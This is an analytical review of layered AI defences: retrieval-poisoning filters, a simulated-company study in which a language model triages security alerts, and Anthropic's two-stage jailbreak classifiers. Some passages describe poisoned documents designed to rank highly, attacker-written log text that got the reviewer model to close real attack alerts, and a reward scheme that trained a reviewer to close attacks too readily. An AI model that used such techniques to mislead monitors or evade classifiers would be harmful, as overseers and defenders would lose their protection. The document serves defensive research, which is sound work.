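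The SVM has a similar problem. It measures the similarity of two rules as $e^{-0.1d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them after rescaling. Each rule is represented by 768 numbers, so $d^2$ for two typical rules is around 1,500 and their similarity is about $e^{-150}$, effectively zero. With these settings, the SVM would probably work like a simple list of approved rules: it would accept the rules it was trained on and flag almost everything else, including genuine new rules.

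The test also doesn't show that two detectors are better than one. The SVM alone caught all 24 false rules and wrongly flagged one genuine rule. Adding a detector under the one-flag rule can't remove a wrong flag, so the SVM in the pair must have had different settings from the one tested alone.

### What the spare candidates buy

The system needs three clean rules from its ten candidates. If the detectors reject each candidate independently with probability $p$, the chance of ending up with fewer than three is

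$$\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{10}{j}(1-p)^j p^{10-j}.$$

For $p=0.5$ this is $(1+10+45)/1024$, or 5.5%. The table shows how the chance of a shortage depends on the number of candidates:

| Probability of rejection | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.9% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 16% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 84% | 38% |

If each candidate has a 0.3 probability of being rejected, adding seven spares reduces the share of searches left with too few candidates from two in three to about one in 630. The replacements rank lower, so they may be less relevant to the command.

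The share of false rules in the database is a poor guide to $p$, because the attacker designs them to rank highly. Even if the detectors make no mistakes, the system is guaranteed to find three genuine rules only when at most seven of the ten candidates are false. The experiments added as many as 20 false rules to the database. If ten of those filled the list, the model would receive no rules. The study would still count this as a success, because its measure checks only that no false rule reached the model.

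The defence also permanently deletes every flagged rule, which limits this problem. In the worst case, 20 false rules could fill two searches, but they would be gone by the third. However, a genuine rule that either detector wrongly flags is also lost permanently. The operator may not notice, because the system still finds three other rules. If the lost rule told units to identify a vehicle before engaging it, an irrelevant rule would help little in its place.

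### Correlated rejections and missed poison

The figures in the table assume independent rejections, but candidates for the same search tend to resemble each other, so a detector that wrongly flags one may well flag several. Suppose the rejection probability is 0.9 in a quarter of searches and 0.1 in the rest. The average is still 0.3, but the system runs short in about 23% of searches instead of 0.16%. Adding candidates helps less when the detectors tend to reject them together.

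Replacing rejected documents can't remove a false one that the detectors missed, and it can make a false document more likely to reach the model. Suppose half the candidates are false, and the detectors miss 10% of those and never reject a genuine one. If the system checked only the top three and dropped any that were flagged, at least one false document would reach the model in 14% of searches. If it kept replacing rejected documents until it had three, the figure would be about 25%, because each replacement is another chance to miss a false one.

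A few missed documents may be enough to change an answer. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) cites PoisonedRAG, an attack that steered answers by adding a small number of texts. It also describes Confundo, a newer attack that trains a model to write false documents that still work after a system reranks or paraphrases them. The gate-guarding study left to future work the testing of attacks designed to evade its detectors.

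Other defences look for different signs of poisoning. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) combines two filters. One uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the other compares the retrieved texts with each other. *RAGuard*'s second layer generates an answer from all the retrieved documents, then regenerates it with each document left out in turn and checks how much it changes. With three documents, this takes four runs of the model. Two false documents that support each other might still get through, because one remains when the other is left out.

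## Two-stage systems in which a model reviews the first stage's flags

SCOUT calls its judge mainly when the fast detectors disagree. In a confirmation chain, the model that is more expensive to run reviews everything the first stage flags and can clear those flags. One such chain looks for attacks in a company's security logs. Another screens conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model, for attempts to get help with weapons.

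### A simulated company

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, by Jérémy Canale, tests the first kind of chain in simulated worlds. Simulation is especially useful here because the researcher knows about every attack, including those that no detector flags.

Each world is a company with 200 employees, 343 devices and 23 services running on 166 machines, which together produce 35 kinds of log. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, such as stolen accounts, insiders who abuse emergency access, and services that copy data out. It also adds harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as large nightly backups or engineers responding to a breakdown. The detectors spend 12 hours learning what is normal, and the main tests cover the next day and a half.

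The simulated company keeps complete logs, and the detectors can nearly always tell which person, device or service an event belongs to. Real logs can be much less helpful. On authentication records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors found staged attacks only once at a tolerable false-alarm rate, in a single alert that covered 19 of 169 attacks. The recall figures below are therefore best cases. The simulated worlds also contain about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of this size would see, so false positives per day are a better guide than precision.

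### How the first stage raises an alert

Rules and statistical baselines scan the logs and produce signals, each with a score $s$. The first stage gives less weight to signals from rules that fire often. If a rule fires $f$ times a day, its signal has the weight

$$w = \frac{s}{1 + f/10}.$$

Each person, device or service has a risk $r$. A new signal with weight $w$ raises the risk to $1-(1-r)(1-w)$, which has the same form as the one-flag formula for independent detectors, with weights in place of detection rates. The risk halves every six hours. The first stage raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either at least two different signals contributed or one had a weight of at least 0.5.

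Suppose a rule that fires twice a day gives an employee's account a score of 0.8, and soon afterwards a rule that fires ten times a day gives it 0.6. The weights are 0.67 and 0.30, so the risk is $1 - 0.33 \times 0.70 = 0.77$, and the first stage raises an alert. If the first rule fired 100 times a day, its weight would be 0.07 and the risk would be 0.35.

Canale calls this method fusion and tests two versions. Flat fusion keeps a separate risk for each person, device or service. Graph fusion also passes 40% of each signal's weight to whatever is directly linked to its source, such as the data a service reads. With the same signals and a limit of ten false positives a day, graph fusion found 81% of the attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, compared with 62% for flat fusion. For attacks confined to one layer, graph fusion found 66% and flat fusion 63%.

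### What a reviewer closes

A language model then reviews each alert. It receives up to 25 of the events behind the alert and some context, such as the employee's role and usual hours, and answers "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" with a stated confidence. If it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closes the alert and no analyst sees it.

The harness is a fixed rule that can override the model. When the model closes an alert, the alert stays closed only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk is below 0.9.

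The next table shows what happened to the 73 attacks in one world, with flat fusion as the first stage. An attack counts as wrongly closed if the reviewer's decisions leave it with no alert. Flash-lite is a small, cheap version of Google's Gemini.

| Reviewer | No alert raised | Wrongly closed | Reach an analyst | Recall | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | – | 39 | 0.53 | 32.7 |
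| Flash-lite | 34 | 17 | 22 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Flash-lite with harness | 34 | 11 | 28 | 0.38 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 34 | 12 | 27 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 34 | 9 | 30 | 0.41 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 4, severe signals bypass it | 34 | 9 | 30 | 0.41 | 2.0 |

The reviewers removed most of the false positives, but they also missed between 23% and 44% of the attacks that the first stage had found. The first stage missed 34 attacks, more than any reviewer did.

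A reviewer can also miss an attack because the system leaves relevant events out of an alert. In six of the 65 alerts based partly on one of these attacks, the 25 events that the model received included none from the attack.

The last row is a form of direct rejection, in which rare and severe signals go to an analyst without the model's approval. Compared with sending everything to Gemini 4, it caught three more attacks and happened to produce fewer false positives. The harness caught six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had wrongly closed and added 4.6 false positives a day.

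### The same reviewer behind a better first stage

Canale recommends a pipeline that replaces flat fusion with graph fusion and uses tuned rules, which have learned exceptions for harmless activity that repeatedly triggers them. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model reviews the rest behind the harness.

In the world from the table, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when it came after flat fusion and 67% in the recommended pipeline, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. Canale attributes the difference to the first stage, but the higher figure also reflects the effects of the harness and the two bypasses.

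Most of the improvement comes from the first stage. The recommended pipeline delivered 49 attacks to analysts instead of 27. Ten of the extra 22 are attacks that flat fusion had not flagged (49 found instead of 39), and the other 12 reached analysts because Gemini 4 no longer closed any attack completely. In a separate test, Canale removed the harness and both bypasses but kept the improved first stage, and Gemini 4 wrongly closed four attacks across three worlds. Even if all four were in this world, 45 of its 73 attacks, or 62%, would have reached an analyst.

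A better first stage makes the reviewer less likely to miss an attack entirely, because graph fusion tends to raise several alerts for the same attack, on the different people, devices and services involved. An attack is lost only if the reviewer closes all of them. Across the three worlds, Gemini 4 received 395 alerts that showed part of an attack and closed 109 of them, or 28%. If it closed alerts independently at that rate, it would lose an attack with one alert 28% of the time and an attack with three alerts only 2% of the time. However, the extra alerts make more work for analysts, who open an average of 4.3 case files for each attack found, compared with 2.2 under flat fusion.

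The recommended pipeline gave these results with different reviewers on the same three worlds, which contain 209 attacks:

| Reviewer | No alert raised | Wrongly closed | Reach an analyst | Recall | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | – | 127 | 0.61 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 82 | 0 | 127 | 0.61 | 5.8 |
| Flash-lite | 82 | 1 | 126 | 0.60 | 11.1 |
| Small local model, one round of training | 82 | 15 | 112 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
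| Same, then reinforcement learning | 82 | 4 | 123 | 0.59 | 7.5 |
| Small local model, two rounds of training | 82 | 0 | 127 | 0.61 | 10.2 |

The reviewer could wrongly close at most 25 of the 127 detected attacks, because the other 102 reached analysts regardless of its decision. The local model with one round of training wrongly closed 15 of those 25. It also produced the fewest false positives, so an operator who compared only false positives would choose the reviewer that loses the most attacks. All the local models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the harness's confidence test never blocked their decisions.

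Gemini 4 lost its perfect record on three worlds that Canale generated after fixing the design, where it wrongly closed four of the 128 attacks that the first stage had found.

An attacker who can write some of the text in the logs may be able to influence the reviewer. Canale had a language model insert innocent explanations into such text and try again after each verdict. Behind flat fusion, flash-lite kept 27 attacks open when the text wasn't altered. When the attacker had up to eight attempts at altering it, flash-lite closed 56% of those attacks, or 30% with the harness. In the recommended pipeline, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks from analysts and failed every time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had another alert that the attacker couldn't alter. Seven attacks are too few to show that the method is safe.

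### Unfamiliar types of attack

Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before tuning the rules and the other ten afterwards. The next table separates familiar from unfamiliar types, with Gemini 4 as the reviewer:

| Attacks | Total | No alert raised | Wrongly closed | Reach an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, first three worlds | 128 | 15 | 0 | 113 (88%) |
| Unfamiliar, first three worlds | 81 | 67 | 0 | 14 (17%) |
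| Familiar, three later worlds | 133 | 21 | 2 | 110 (83%) |
| Unfamiliar, three later worlds | 83 | 67 | 2 | 14 (17%) |

Of the 164 unfamiliar attacks, the first stage missed 134, and Gemini 4 wrongly closed two of the flagged ones. In the first three worlds, Gemini 4 did as well on unfamiliar attacks as a perfect reviewer could, but 83% of them still got through because a reviewer can't catch attacks that the first stage doesn't flag.

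Canale attributes the gap to tuning on known attacks, but some of the gap may exist because the unfamiliar types are harder to detect. The familiar group includes all eight types of attack inside containers (the isolated environments in which services run), and simple rules catch most of these from one telltale action. The unfamiliar group includes three types of bulk data copying that show up only as an unusual volume in a single log, and none of the original detectors measured volume in those logs.

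Canale later added detectors for those volumes. In ten other worlds, these detectors found 29 of 39 such attacks without adding false positives, and in the first three worlds above they raised the first stage's recall from 0.61 to 0.69. They were written to fill a known gap, so these results give little evidence of whether the first stage would catch an unfamiliar attack.

Training the reviewer can also make it worse on unfamiliar attacks. In a separate test on alert types left out of training, the local model wrongly closed 36% of the attack alerts after one round of ordinary training. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed 43% to 86% of them across six runs.

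Canale hypothesizes that the reward explains this. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and sending it to an analyst earned nothing, while closing an attack lost 1 point and sending it to an analyst earned 0.5. If an alert has probability $p$ of being an attack, closing it earns $1-2p$ on average and sending it on earns $0.5p$, so closing is better whenever $p < 0.4$. The reward therefore treats a missed attack as only 1.5 times as bad as a needless review. Two runs with a much larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

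### Two-stage Constitutional Classifiers

A better reviewer can help indirectly by clearing false alarms reliably enough that the operator can make the first stage more sensitive. Anthropic uses this approach to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

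Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Some answers look harmless unless one knows the question, so the researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both together. Paid testers found two serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. Reading the prompt and answer together apparently worked better than reading them separately, but it used 50% more computation.

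To reduce that cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front. It read every exchange, and a larger classifier read only the exchanges it flagged. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads no text at all. It works as follows:

1. While Claude writes an answer, the probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside Claude's own network. It averages this score over recent tokens (words or parts of words), so that one odd token doesn't cause a flag.
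2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues as normal.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a separate classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange.
4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score, and refuses if the total is high enough.

The last step means this isn't quite an all-flags rule. If the probe's score is 4 and the classifier's is −2, the total is 1.3, which may be enough for a refusal even though the classifier alone would have cleared the exchange. The probe can therefore make up for some of the classifier's misses, but not the other way around.

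### How the first threshold was set

In the two-classifier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to limit missed attacks and the second to limit needless refusals. They chose the first so that the first classifier flagged "the vast majority" of attacks from earlier internal testing, and accepted that it would also flag about 10% of ordinary traffic. They chose the second so that the larger classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

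This division of work is sensible, but the first threshold limits misses only on attacks that resemble the earlier ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives no such rule for the probe's threshold and reports only the resulting escalation rate, about 5.5% of traffic.

In OpenAI's two-stage filter, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the first stage has the easier task of checking whether the content is about a sensitive subject such as biology. A slower classifier then checks whether the content is harmful. An attacker would have to hide both the subject and the harm, but the slower classifier also has to process many harmless biology questions.

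### Measured cost, refusals and detection

The table compares four versions of Anthropic's system. A jailbreak counts as serious if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Computation (previous system = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 8.9 |
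| Two classifiers in a chain | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 5.1 |

The saving in computation is large. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the original system, reports that it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. So 3.5% of the old overhead would be about 0.8% of the model's own computation, which agrees with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

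Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The fall is much smaller against their own version of the previous system, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

The evidence on detection is encouraging but thin. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, but none that got detailed answers to all eight questions. If discoveries are independent, testers making the same 198,000 attempts would have found at most one serious jailbreak about 48% of the time even if the final system were no better than the chain of two classifiers. Experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against the chain of two classifiers.

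These figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, not the share of attacks caught. Cunningham and colleagues also don't report which stage failed when a jailbreak succeeded, so their results can't be divided into first-stage and second-stage losses as Canale's can.

### What a sensitive first stage costs

For Anthropic, the main drawback of a more sensitive first stage is the extra computation. If one run of the larger classifier takes 1 unit of computation, the smaller classifier takes about a third of a unit and escalates 10% of traffic, so the chain of two classifiers takes $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units per exchange. The probe takes almost no computation and escalates 5.5%, so the final system takes about 0.055 units. That is about one-eighth as much, in line with the measured saving.

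The probe uses so little computation that nearly all the overhead comes from escalated exchanges. Doubling the escalated share to 11% would raise the overhead only from about 0.8% to 1.7% of the model's computation. It would also add few refusals if the classifier remained as selective, because the system refuses fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalates. Cunningham and colleagues don't measure how many more attacks this would catch.

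Model calls are also cheap in Canale's system, at about one US cent each for Gemini 4, but the reviewer is much less selective. It removed about 90% of false positives when it reviewed every alert from flat fusion, and about two-thirds in the recommended pipeline, where some alerts bypass it. On Canale's standard worlds, removing the tuning and the stronger weighting by rarity from graph fusion increased the share of attacks found from 71% to 76%, but it also increased false positives from 19 to 688 a day. Reviewing the additional false positives would cost about $9 a day. If the reviewer closed 90% of them, analysts would still have about 67 more to investigate each day, and the system would find at most five more attacks in every hundred.
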